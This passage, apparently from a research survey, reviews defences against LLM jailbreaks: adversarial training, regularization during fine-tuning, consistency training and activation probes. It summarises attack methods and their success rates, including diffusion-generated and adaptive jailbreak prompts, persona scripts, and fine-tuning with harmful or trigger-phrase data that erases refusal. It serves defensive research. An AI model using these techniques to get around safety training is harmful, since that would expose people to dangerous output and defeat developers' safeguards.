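Circuit breakers, a related defence, remap the model's internal states that represent harmful content to states that lead to refusal, according to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026).

### Two ways to fall short

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fail because its data miss much of what people write or because its search is too weak, and that researchers have worked mostly on the search. A little algebra separates the two errors. Let ℓ be the highest loss that any allowed disturbance could cause on a given prompt. Three averages matter:

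- R_true is the average of ℓ over all the prompts that could lead to harmful answers.
- R_data is the average of ℓ over the training prompts only.
- R_found is the average loss that the search actually finds on the training prompts.

Developers want R_true to be low, but they only see R_found. The difference is

R_true − R_found = (R_true − R_data) + (R_data − R_found)

The first bracket is the error from the data and the second is the error from the search. The second can't be negative, because no search can find a loss above the maximum. Suppose R_true is 0.9, R_data is 0.4 and R_found is 0.1. The developers believe their model is nearly safe, but they underestimate R_true by 0.8. A perfect search would remove 0.3 of that error and leave 0.5.

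The data error corresponds roughly to what the coverage account describes, and the search error to what the worst-case account describes. But the boundary between them depends on Δ. Failing on the past-tense version of a request counts as a data error if Δ contains only small disturbances, because that version lies outside Δ, but it would count as a search error if Δ contained every rewording. Hu and colleagues set practically no limit on the size of a disturbance in their experiments and limited only the number of search steps, so the boundary there depends on how far the search gets.

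Hu and colleagues draw a matching distinction between attacks. A data-specific prompt is one that would often come before a harmful answer in ordinary text. Models learn from much the same text, so such a prompt should work on many of them. A model-specific prompt exploits a quirk of one network and should rarely work on others. Optimized suffixes are the clearest example. They also call random misspellings model-specific, which is odd because nobody tunes those to any model.

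They use a diffusion language model to cover more of the data-specific prompts. Most language models only continue text, but a diffusion model learns to fill gaps anywhere in it, so it can take a harmful answer and propose prompts that might have come before it. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this as an attack. With 100 attempts per request, the generated prompts succeeded on 53% of requests to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, compared with 13% for random misspellings and 4% for suffixes optimized on a Llama model. The generator had no access to GPT-5, so this is good evidence that some jailbreaks are data-specific.

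Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests, kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect, and applied CAT around each one. They call this distributional adversarial training (DAT).

### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the data error. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let ε be the average distance, over harmful answers, between the real prompts that lead to an answer and the generated ones. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

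|R_true − R_gen| ≤ 2Mε

where R_gen is the average worst-case loss on generated prompts. The proof is short. Let d be the distance between the real and generated prompts for one particular harmful answer. Moving from the real prompts to the generated ones then changes the average loss for that answer by at most 2Md. Some answers may have a d larger than ε, but the average of d over all harmful answers is at most ε, which gives the bound.

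For example, suppose the loss is the chance of a harmful answer, so M can be 1, and the model's risk on generated prompts is 20%. If ε is 0.05, its true risk is at most 30%. If ε is 0.4, the bound is 100%, which holds for any model. The generator therefore has to be very accurate before the bound is useful, and nobody can measure ε, because nobody has the full distribution of real prompts.

The training also departs from the theorem in two ways. The theorem requires a bounded loss, but the training loss uses log probabilities, which are unbounded. Clipping the loss would fix this, as the paper notes, but the researchers removed CAT's cut-offs because the models did better without them. They also kept only the 16 most effective prompts out of every 1,000, so the training prompts no longer follow the generator's distribution. The theorem still gives a reason to expect a better generator to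 help, but its guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained.

The bound also limits only the average risk, and an attacker can search for the rare prompts that still work.

### Results on Llama 3

Hu and colleagues tested several defences on Llama 3 8B with JailbreakBench's 100 requests. The attacks were optimized suffixes, PAIR, 1,000 randomly misspelled versions of each request, 1,000 repeats of the plain request, and 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. An attack counted as successful on a request if any answer scored above 0.5 with the StrongREJECT judge. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from XSTest that the model answered.

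| Defence | Suffix | PAIR | Misspelling | Plain request | Generated prompts | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
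| Generated data, no search | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

At least one attack worked on 88% of requests to the CAT model but only 36% of requests to the DAT model. On Qwen2.5 14B, the shares were 93% for CAT, 75% for MixAT and 18% for DAT.

The model trained on generated data without a worst-case search helps to separate the two errors. Generated prompts succeeded on only 23% of requests to this model, but misspellings succeeded on 88%. Against CAT, misspellings succeeded on 0% and generated prompts on 88%. Better data and better search each fixed something the other didn't, so both errors seem to matter. The evidence is limited, though, because each half of the argument depends on one attack. Misspelled requests could also count as a kind of input that the data lacked.

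The generated data also gave some protection against attacks it didn't contain. The success rate fell from 30% to 13% for PAIR and from 39% to 20% for suffixes, but misspellings still worked nearly as often as before. The coverage account predicts roughly this pattern when developers add one kind of example. The model also answered fewer harmless requests, so a general increase in refusal may explain part of the drop.

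In the first of two further experiments on the generated data, the researchers raised the number of different prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16. The success rate of generated prompts fell from 54% to 22%, while the models still answered around 40% of harmless requests. The researchers say they matched the number of training updates across their models. If they did so here too, they changed the variety of the safety data but not the amount of training, so the experiment could isolate the effect of coverage.

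In the second experiment, Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts for each request and another on the 16 least effective. When the two models answered harmless requests at equal rates, the generated prompts broke 22% of requests with the model trained on effective prompts and 61% with the other. Training on a single effective prompt per request worked better than training on 16 ineffective ones. Because the prompts were ranked by how well they worked on the target model, the experiment mainly shows that successful attacks are better training examples than failed ones, though Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts need to be data-specific. Success seems to be a good guide to which attacks to train on within a single type, but Zhou and colleagues found it a poor guide to which types to train on.

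DAT also makes models answer fewer harmless requests. The share that Llama 3 8B answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, the same as with CAT. On Qwen2.5 14B, it fell from 74.8% to 46.4% with DAT and to 54.4% with CAT. Circuit breakers do much better on this measure, but their training included XSTest data. When Hu and colleagues tuned DAT to answer nearly as many harmless requests as the original Llama model, it lost most of its advantage and was about as resistant to generated prompts as the earlier methods.

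### How far the test resembled the training

Almost all of DAT's lead comes from one attack, and that attack uses the same technique as DAT's training data. Without the generated prompts, CAT and DAT are about equal. The other four attacks together broke between 13% and 17% of requests to the CAT model and between 8% and 18% of requests to the DAT model. For MixAT the range is 4% to 10%, so MixAT would probably come first. (The lower limit is the best single attack, and the upper limit assumes that no two attacks broke the same request.)

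The training requests came from HarmBench and the test requests from JailbreakBench, so the model had to generalize to new requests. But in both cases a diffusion model generated the prompt from a harmful answer, and the paper lists only one such model. Three of the five researchers who introduced the attack also worked on DAT. The result is good evidence that training on one kind of prompt protects against new prompts of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that DAT has closed the gap between safety data and everything people might write.

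Past-tense questions and translations would have made a better test. Hu and colleagues give both as examples of the gap they want to close at the start of their paper, but they report no results for either.

Some evidence for the gap doesn't depend on DAT. Lüdke and colleagues had an uncensored Llama model write 2,000 plain paraphrases of each request, with no optimization. At least one paraphrase worked for 59% of requests to the LAT model, 41% to the model with circuit breakers and 20% to the MixAT model. MixAT had trained on rewritten requests, which may explain why it did best. These models resist many elaborate attacks, but simple rewording can still succeed after enough attempts. Generated prompts succeeded more often, at 98%, 100% and 88% respectively.

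The size of the gap depends heavily on scoring. When Lüdke and colleagues replaced StrongREJECT with the HarmBench judge, the success of generated prompts against MixAT fell from 88% to 45%. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues repeated the attack with half as many attempts as Hu and colleagues and counted only answers that StrongREJECT scored above 0.8. Success on the same 100 requests fell from 88% to 16% with CAT, from 94% to 19% with LAT and from 92% to 29% with circuit breakers. The generator's settings also differed, and the CAT models may not have been identical. Still, many of the earlier successes probably came from counting mildly harmful answers or allowing many attempts.

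An "at least one attack" success rate also depends on which attacks are tested. Dékány and colleagues reported a rate below 20% for MixAT, but Hu and colleagues used a different set of attacks, and one new attack was enough to raise the rate to 77%.

### Giving more weight to hard examples

WARDEN, a method from May 2026, deals with rare and difficult prompts without generating new ones. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, start from the observation that CAT averages the loss equally over its training examples. A few examples on which the model does very badly can get lost in that average. WARDEN instead prepares for the worst distribution Q within a fixed KL divergence of the training data P. For a batch of examples with losses L₁, L₂ and so on, this leads to an objective built around

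t · log( average of exp(Lᵢ / t) )

which gives each example a weight proportional to exp(Lᵢ / t). The number t controls how strongly training concentrates on the hardest examples. Take three examples with losses of 0, 0 and 2. When t is 10, their weights are about 31%, 31% and 38%, which is close to an ordinary average. When t is 1, the third example gets 79% of the weight. One version of WARDEN recalculates t at every step.

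Q can change the proportions of the training prompts but can't include new ones, however large the permitted divergence. KL divergence averages log( Q(x) / P(x) ) over prompts drawn from Q, so if Q gives any probability to a prompt that the training data lack, P(x) is zero and the divergence is infinite. If the data contain three past-tense questions among 10,000 prompts, WARDEN can make those three count for much more, but it can't add one if there are none. The proof in the paper uses this limit on Q, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee protection against substantially different attacks.

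WARDEN prepares a model for a change in the proportions of familiar sources but not for a new source, a distinction Koh and colleagues make between types of distribution shift. This is still useful because some types of harm are rare in safety data and common in tests. The embedding search also covers some unfamiliar inputs around each training prompt, but CAT already does that.

WARDEN's results fit this description. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 40 requests, using the plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and two optimized attacks, but not generated prompts. On Mistral 7B, adding WARDEN to a variant of CAT cut the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%. The gains were smaller where the original defence was already strong. On Llama 3 8B, one version of WARDEN reduced the average rate from 6.25% to 4.5%, but a CAT model that other researchers had released had a rate of 1.25%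 without WARDEN.

Concentrating on hard examples can also increase over-refusal. On Zephyr 7B, WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but it also lowered the share of simple harmless requests the model answered from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Mistral 7B, allowing more divergence from the training data improved protection only up to a moderate setting. Beyond that, protection got worse, perhaps because training then concentrated on too few examples.

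### Attackers that adapt

Adversarial training prepares a model for the search its developers used, but an attacker can build a new search against the finished model. Limbach and colleagues argue that weak attacks have repeatedly made defences look better than they are. They started with the same kind of diffusion model and trained it on each target model's answers, without access to the target's weights, so that it learned to write prompts that worked on that target. The table combines the 60 requests they used for this training with 40 that they held back.

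| Defence on Llama 3 8B | Generated prompts, no adaptation | Attacker adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 16% | 55% |
| LAT | 19% | 51% |
| Circuit breakers | 29% | 66% |

Adapting the attack roughly doubled or tripled its success rate. The attacker did about as well on the held-back requests as on the training requests, so it had learned something general about each defence. Adding a separate filter to the circuit-breaker model helped, but the attack still succeeded on 35% of the training requests and 57% of the held-back ones.

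These success rates are probably too high, because the attacker had learned to get high scores from the same judge that evaluated the results. One of the researchers checked a sample of the answers without knowing which attack had produced them, and found that many the judge had labeled harmful were not. The researchers estimate that automatic judges can overstate success by up to 213%. Correcting for this lowered the rate against circuit breakers substantially, but the adapted attacker still clearly outperformed the unadapted one.

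These results also make it harder to separate data-specific attacks from model-specific ones. An attacker adapted to one well-defended model often worked on other well-defended models, but poorly on models with much weaker or stronger defences. It seems to have learned weaknesses that similar defences share, rather than general features of text or quirks of a single network.

Limbach and colleagues did not test DAT. DAT's training on generated prompts should make their attack harder, because the attack starts from such prompts. But DAT's 36% came from attacks much less effective than theirs against other defended models, so an attacker adapted to DAT would probably exceed 36% under the same scoring.

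## Regularization during safety training and later fine-tuning

Regularization limits how far training can move a model or what the model can learn from its inputs, whereas adversarial training changes the inputs themselves. Developers use regularization to keep a model close to its starting point during safety training, and researchers blame this for some jailbreaks. Developers also use it to stop later fine-tuning from erasing refusal and to make a model treat a disguised request like the plain one, and researchers recommend both uses as defences. These views can both be right, because keeping a model near an earlier version preserves that version's behaviour, whether good or bad.

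### The KL penalty as a source of conflict

Part of the case for the override account rests on the quantity that developers maximize. For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a third term to the standard RLHF objective:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets how much predicting it well counts in the objective. Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the last two terms. Training balances the reward for refusing against staying close to earlier behaviour, so an attacker can look for prompts where refusing would depart especially far from that behaviour. They argue that the conflict persists in larger models because the same principles of attack worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, though individual prompts needed changes. They suggest that a full solution may require building in human values from the start of pretraining.

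Changing β would test this argument. In the earlier example of the override account, safety training multiplies the odds of refusing by 99, and the attack exactly cancels this. β divides the exponent in that multiplier, so halving β squares the multiplier to 9,801, and the model then refuses 99% of the time despite the attack. But if the coverage account is right and the reward doesn't favour refusing a strange request, the multiplier is 1 whatever β is. Wei and colleagues couldn't run this experiment because they couldn't retrain GPT-4 or Claude.

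Their argument has two weak points. First, the penalty keeps the model close to π₀, the model just before reinforcement learning, which is not the base model they describe. π₀ has usually been instruction-tuned, and if that tuning taught some refusals, the penalty protects them. Second, the formula describes the best behaviour only on prompts that appear in training. For a jailbreak that isn't among those prompts, neither the reward nor the penalty applies directly, so the model's response depends on how it generalizes.

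Su and colleagues (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, which also contains a theorem about when jailbreaks are unavoidable, blame the KL term for a related reason. Pretraining text includes harmful material, so π₀ gives harmful answers a real chance, and the penalty discourages the trained model from removing it. Their altered objective keeps the penalty but changes what it compares. For a harmful prompt x, they maximize

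E[r(x, y)] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|xₛ) )

where xₛ is a safer version of x, such as the same request with a reminder to answer responsibly. The model now has to stay close to how π₀ would answer the safer prompt.

The average attack success rate fell from 42.00% to 36.95% on HarmBench requests and from 28.40% to 20.89% on AdvBench requests. Some variations of the method produced almost no improvement or made the results worse.

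These results give the override account some support, but not much. The altered objective is mathematically the same as the original with an extra reward of

β · log( π₀(y|xₛ) / π₀(y|x) )

for each answer y. This raises the reward for answers that the safer prompt makes more likely, so it amounts to giving safety more weight. The override account predicts that this should weaken many attacks, and on average it did. Yet roughly seven-eighths of the successes on HarmBench and three-quarters of those on AdvBench remained. If the KL term were the main cause of jailbreaks, one would expect a larger drop. A defender of the override account could reply that the change was too small. A defender of the coverage account could say that the stronger lesson didn't carry over to prompts unlike those in training.

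The KL penalty may also contribute to shallow safety alignment. Qi and colleagues describe safety training as using most of a KL "budget" on the first few tokens. Suppose that π₀, once it has begun to comply, switches to a refusal in only 1 of 10,000 answers. If the reward is the same for late and early refusals, the multiplier of 99 raises that rate to about 1%. A model trained exactly to the optimum could then refuse 99% of plain requests and still finish 99% of the harmful answers it had begun.

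On this reasoning, better coverage of half-written answers would achieve little while the penalty stayed in force. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples worked well, but their training objective held the model to its earlier behaviour only on harmless requests and didn't limit how far its behaviour could change on harmful ones. The training therefore both filled a gap in the data and left out the penalty on harmful requests, so its success fits the override account better than it first appears to.

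### Protecting refusal during later fine-tuning

Once a model refuses reliably, keeping it close to its current behaviour during later fine-tuning helps protect its safety training. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a small amount of harmful data can undo that training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. The first few tokens of its answers changed the most.

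Qi and colleagues therefore designed a fine-tuning objective that protects those tokens. Training minimizes

−E[ Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log( π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ) ]

where π_aligned is the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, yₜ is the token at position t of the example answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A larger βₜ holds that position closer to the original model. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 after that.

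The formula is easier to understand through its effect on each update. If fine-tuning has already made a token R times as likely as it was, the objective multiplies the ordinary training signal for that token by

2 / (1 + R^βₜ)

At the start, R is 1, so the signal is at full strength. Once a token has become 20 times as likely, the signal is multiplied by about 0.37 at the first position, 0.005 at the next four, and 0.85 at later positions. The model can therefore keep learning the body of an answer while the opening almost stops changing.

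The constraint does nothing until the model has changed, so a few large early updates can break refusal before the constraint takes effect. Qi and colleagues therefore added a warmup, which gradually increases the update size over the first ten updates. The table gives the rate of harmful answers by Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary training | Warmup only | Constraint only | Constraint and warmup |
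|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Harmful answers after a secret phrase (tested with the phrase) | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8k maths problems | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

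When the model was fine-tuned on the 100 harmful examples, most of the protection came from the constraint. On harmless data, warmup alone worked nearly as well as the full method, while the constraint alone had almost no effect on the conversation summaries. Much of the damage from harmless fine-tuning seems to come from the first few updates. On the summaries, the rate had already reached 22.1% after ten of more than 600 steps.

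The full method can also make ordinary fine-tuning less effective. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama 2's accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it only to 37.4%. Gemma 7B's accuracy was not reduced, reaching 63.6% with the constraint and 63.3% without it. Protecting the opening of an answer more strongly than the rest matters. Applying the strongest setting to every token of Llama 2's answers cut the harmful rate to 0.5% after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, but GSM8k accuracy fell to 2.1%. Applying the weakest setting to every token left the harmful rate at 86.2%.

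Recovery examples also made refusal more durable, without any constraint. After fine-tuning on the same 100 harmful examples, the model trained with recovery examples gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original model.

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) protect particular words instead of particular positions. They compared Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with its base model on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant". Making these tokens more likely in the base model cut its rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%. Forbidding them raised the rate only to 41.5%, so safety does not depend entirely on them.

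During fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues add a KL penalty that applies only to these tokens and is strongest for those whose probability safety training raised most. They tested it by fine-tuning four models on 4,500 maths problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. With the penalty, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 29.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 94.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its maths accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. For Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty reduced the harmful rate from 87.0% to zero.

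Qi and colleagues' constraint did much worse in the same test, at 80.0% on Qwen and 78.5% on Llama. It also kept Qwen from improving at maths, leaving its accuracy at 55.95%, slightly below where it started. The test used five times as many harmful examples as the original study and trained small add-on matrices instead of the model's main weights, so it isn't a direct repeat. Still, the constraint seems less dependable than the original results suggested.

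The choice of tokens explains only a small part of Wang and colleagues' gain. In a test with news classification, a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary left a harmful rate of 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. Changing the reference produced the largest drop, to 10.5%. A safety-trained model given a harmful training example is itself more likely to continue it, so it is a poor reference for safe behaviour at that point. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed in the model's predictions from the answer alone, without the request. The reference matters for much the same reason as in *Mission Impossible*, where Su and colleagues changed the prompt given to π₀.

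All of these results concern models whose weights have changed, and the researchers mostly tested them with plain harmful requests. A jailbreak changes the prompt, not the weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. They add to the evidence that refusal depends heavily on how an answer begins, which helps explain why forced openings work, but they don't support either account of why disguised requests work over the other. The protection also requires the developer to run the fine-tuning, since anyone else who has the weights can leave the constraint out.

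### Ordinary regularizers

Standard regularizers might improve generalization with fewer resources. Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at each update, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Both discourage a network from relying on a few narrow cues. If models learn to refuse by recognizing the typical wording of harmful requests, either might help them refuse harmful requests worded in other ways. There seem to be no controlled tests of this idea. Such a test would repeat the same safety training with different amounts of weight decay or dropout, then compare how often unseen attacks succeed.

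Published studies usually don't test the effects of regularization settings. For example, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), which compares ways to preserve safety during later fine-tuning, uses a weight decay of 0.01 in some runs and zero in others. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also differs between those runs, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of weight decay.

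The nearest evidence concerns the learning rate. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) examines fine-tuning on harmless examples selected because they damage safety. Harmfulness rose to a plateau once the learning rate exceeded 5 × 10⁻⁵, and it tended to peak when each update used 10 to 20 examples. The paper recommends smaller updates as a simple precaution, which is consistent with the benefit Qi and colleagues got from warmup. However, this evidence again concerns changes to a model's weights rather than jailbreak prompts.

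Sharpness-aware training looks for weights where small changes barely increase the loss, so it might protect a model against later fine-tuning. It's less clear why it would help with unfamiliar prompts. Two recent papers apply related ideas to safety. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) proposes selectively controlling the geometry of training, and *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) uses zeroth-order optimization, which estimates weight updates from changes in the loss alone. Neither method is a standard regularizer, so standard ones would still be worth testing.

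### Training for consistent answers

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train a model to refuse disguised requests by using its own refusals of the plain versions as training examples, so nobody has to write the refusals.

They tested two versions. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers the plain request, and training then makes it more likely to give that same answer to the disguised one. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activity and minimizes

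average over t and l of ‖ h(disguised) − h₀(plain) ‖²

where h is the activity at token t and layer l of the model in training, and h₀ is the activity before training. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

The researchers built the training data from HarmBench requests by putting them inside role-play scripts, adding text before or after them, or hiding them in lists of harmless requests. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model. For comparison, they also trained on refusals written by an older model, and used direct preference optimization to favour the model's response to the plain request over its response to the disguised one. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off.

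| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Refusals from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Direct preference optimization | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

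BCT nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm. Many of the attacks it stopped, such as role play, are ones that Wei and colleagues classify as competing objectives. About a thousand examples were enough, which fits the coverage account. The override account can explain the result only if the training also strengthened refusal in general. It probably did to some extent on Gemini, which answered far fewer harmless requests after training. General caution is a less convincing explanation for Gemma 3 27B, where BCT cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% with smaller side effects. The share of harmless requests that Gemma answered stayed at 93.0% on XSTest and fell from 97.1% to 89.4% on WildJailbreak.

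How far the training generalized is uncertain, because Irpan and colleagues tested both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks but didn't report the results separately. The proportional drop was smaller on WildguardTest than on ClearHarm for all five models, but the two sets also contain different requests, so the gap may be unrelated to unfamiliar attacks.

BCT's benefit may also come less from consistency than from the new examples. Irpan and colleagues point out that BCT amounts to adding disguised versions of existing refusals to the training data. Training on an older model's refusals also worked well. On Gemma 3 4B, it cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT, though the model then answered fewer harmless requests. BCT's advantage is mainly practical, because developers who change their rules can generate new examples without rewriting an old dataset.

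Gemini's decline on WildJailbreak suggests that it did not simply learn to ignore the disguise. WildJailbreak's harmless requests resemble jailbreaks in style, and a model that ignored the style would answer them as readily as before. But every disguised request in training was harmful, so a model could do equally well in training by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would reduce over-refusal, but they left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation. Consistency training also can't improve on the model's answer to the plain request. If the model already complies with a plain harmful request, the training would spread the harmful answer to other forms of that request.

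ACT had much weaker effects on Gemini, but on Gemma 2 27B it cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 71.3% to 13.5% without reducing the share of harmless requests answered. On Gemini, combining ACT with BCT worked no better than BCT alone. The two methods seem to change a model in different ways. During BCT, Gemma 3 4B's internal activity on the two versions of a prompt grew more different even as its answers became more consistent. This result comes from experiments on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, so it may not hold for jailbreaks.

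## What happens inside the model during a jailbreak

A jailbroken model may fail to detect that a request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. Both failures can produce the same text, so attack success rates don't distinguish them, but measurements of the model's internal activity might. If the model processes the request much like a harmless one, it has probably failed to detect the harm. If its internal activity still marks the request as harmful, something must be preventing that detection from leading to a refusal.

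### Reading and changing activations

As a language model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of thousands of numbers for each token and updates the list at every layer. These numbers are its activations. Researchers look for directions in them, which are combinations of the numbers that vary with some property of the text. The usual method averages the activations for two sets of prompts and subtracts one average from the other:

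r = (average of h over harmful prompts) − (average of h over harmless prompts)

Here h is the activations at a chosen token and layer. The further a new prompt's activations lie along the direction r, the more harmful the prompt looks by this measure. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to do a similar job.

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations while the model runs, without changing the prompt. They can add the direction r to an activation h, giving h + αr, where α sets the strength, or remove it, giving h − (h · r̂)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Controls matter because any large disturbance can change what a model writes. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, got a jailbroken model to refuse every time by replacing its activations at the start of the answer with the average for harmful prompts. Replacing them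 with the average for harmless prompts worked just as well, so the effect didn't depend on whether the prompts were harmful.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used the subtraction method to find a "refusal direction" in 13 open-weight chat models. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, while removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones and left their general abilities intact. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later reported several independent directions that affect refusal.

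Jailbreak prompts lower a model's activation along the refusal direction, according to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025). That doesn't explain much, since any model that is about to comply should show less sign of refusing. The direction also comes from comparing harmful requests, which chat models mostly refuse, with harmless ones, which they mostly answer, so the drop can't show whether a jailbreak kept the model from recognizing the harm or only from refusing.

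### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by also studying the model's mistakes: harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. They measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with markers for the start of the model's answer.

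At the end of the request, the model's internal representations of harmful requests that it answered resembled those of other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those of harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that it refused showed the reverse pattern. The model therefore seems to detect harm first and determine whether to refuse slightly later. The directions for harmfulness and refusal are nearly unrelated in Llama 2, where Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap).

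Models also refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers left out the markers after the request, which agrees with the earlier finding that Llama 3.1 8B was much less safe without its chat format.

To check that the directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues added to each request a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The researchers conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

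The test shows that the directions differ, but it is weaker evidence that the judgement stays the same. In the researchers' other example, a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". The model is unlikely to have decided that bombs are harmless, so the direction probably just makes negative words more likely. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, and the researchers agreed that the direction may act on refusal words more than on any general idea of declining.

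Jailbreak prompts generally produced a weak refusal signal, but for some of them the harm signal stayed strong. The researchers tested the harm signal as a detector on prompts that had successfully jailbroken the model. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts, compared with 17.8% for the filter Llama Guard 3. So for most persuasion attacks, usable information about the harm was present in the model while it complied. For the other 25%, either the model did not represent the harm or the detector failed to pick it up.

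Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harm signal barely changed. Training can therefore greatly change whether a model refuses harmful requests, with little effect on whether it recognizes them as harmful. Safety training plausibly works similarly.

### Attacks that hide the harm

Harm recognition fails under some attacks. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three types of successful jailbreak. The table shows results from a late layer, where the two signals are most distinct.

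| Input | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present | Both strong |
| Persona script | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Request rewritten by another model (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| Request disguised as a coding task | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

Persona scripts fit the override account's prediction that the model recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse. Coding tasks fit the coverage account, because the prompt looks almost harmless to the model. PAIR is harder to classify. Its rewriting may make a request seem more innocent, as past-tense questions do, so a weaker harm signal could be partly correct. But the model also complied while its refusal signal was present, so that signal can't fully determine whether the model refuses.

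The harm signal returned during the answer for persona scripts and PAIR. By then the model's input included its own harmful text, so the signal's return doesn't show that the model had detected harm in the prompt. But the model did have information it could have used to stop. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, which train a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, may work by teaching it to use that information.

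*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced the model's perception of harm. A direction extracted from one class of jailbreak also made quite different classes less effective, which suggests a common mechanism. The two studies' findings can't both hold for jailbreaks in general, but each may hold for the attacks and directions used in that study.

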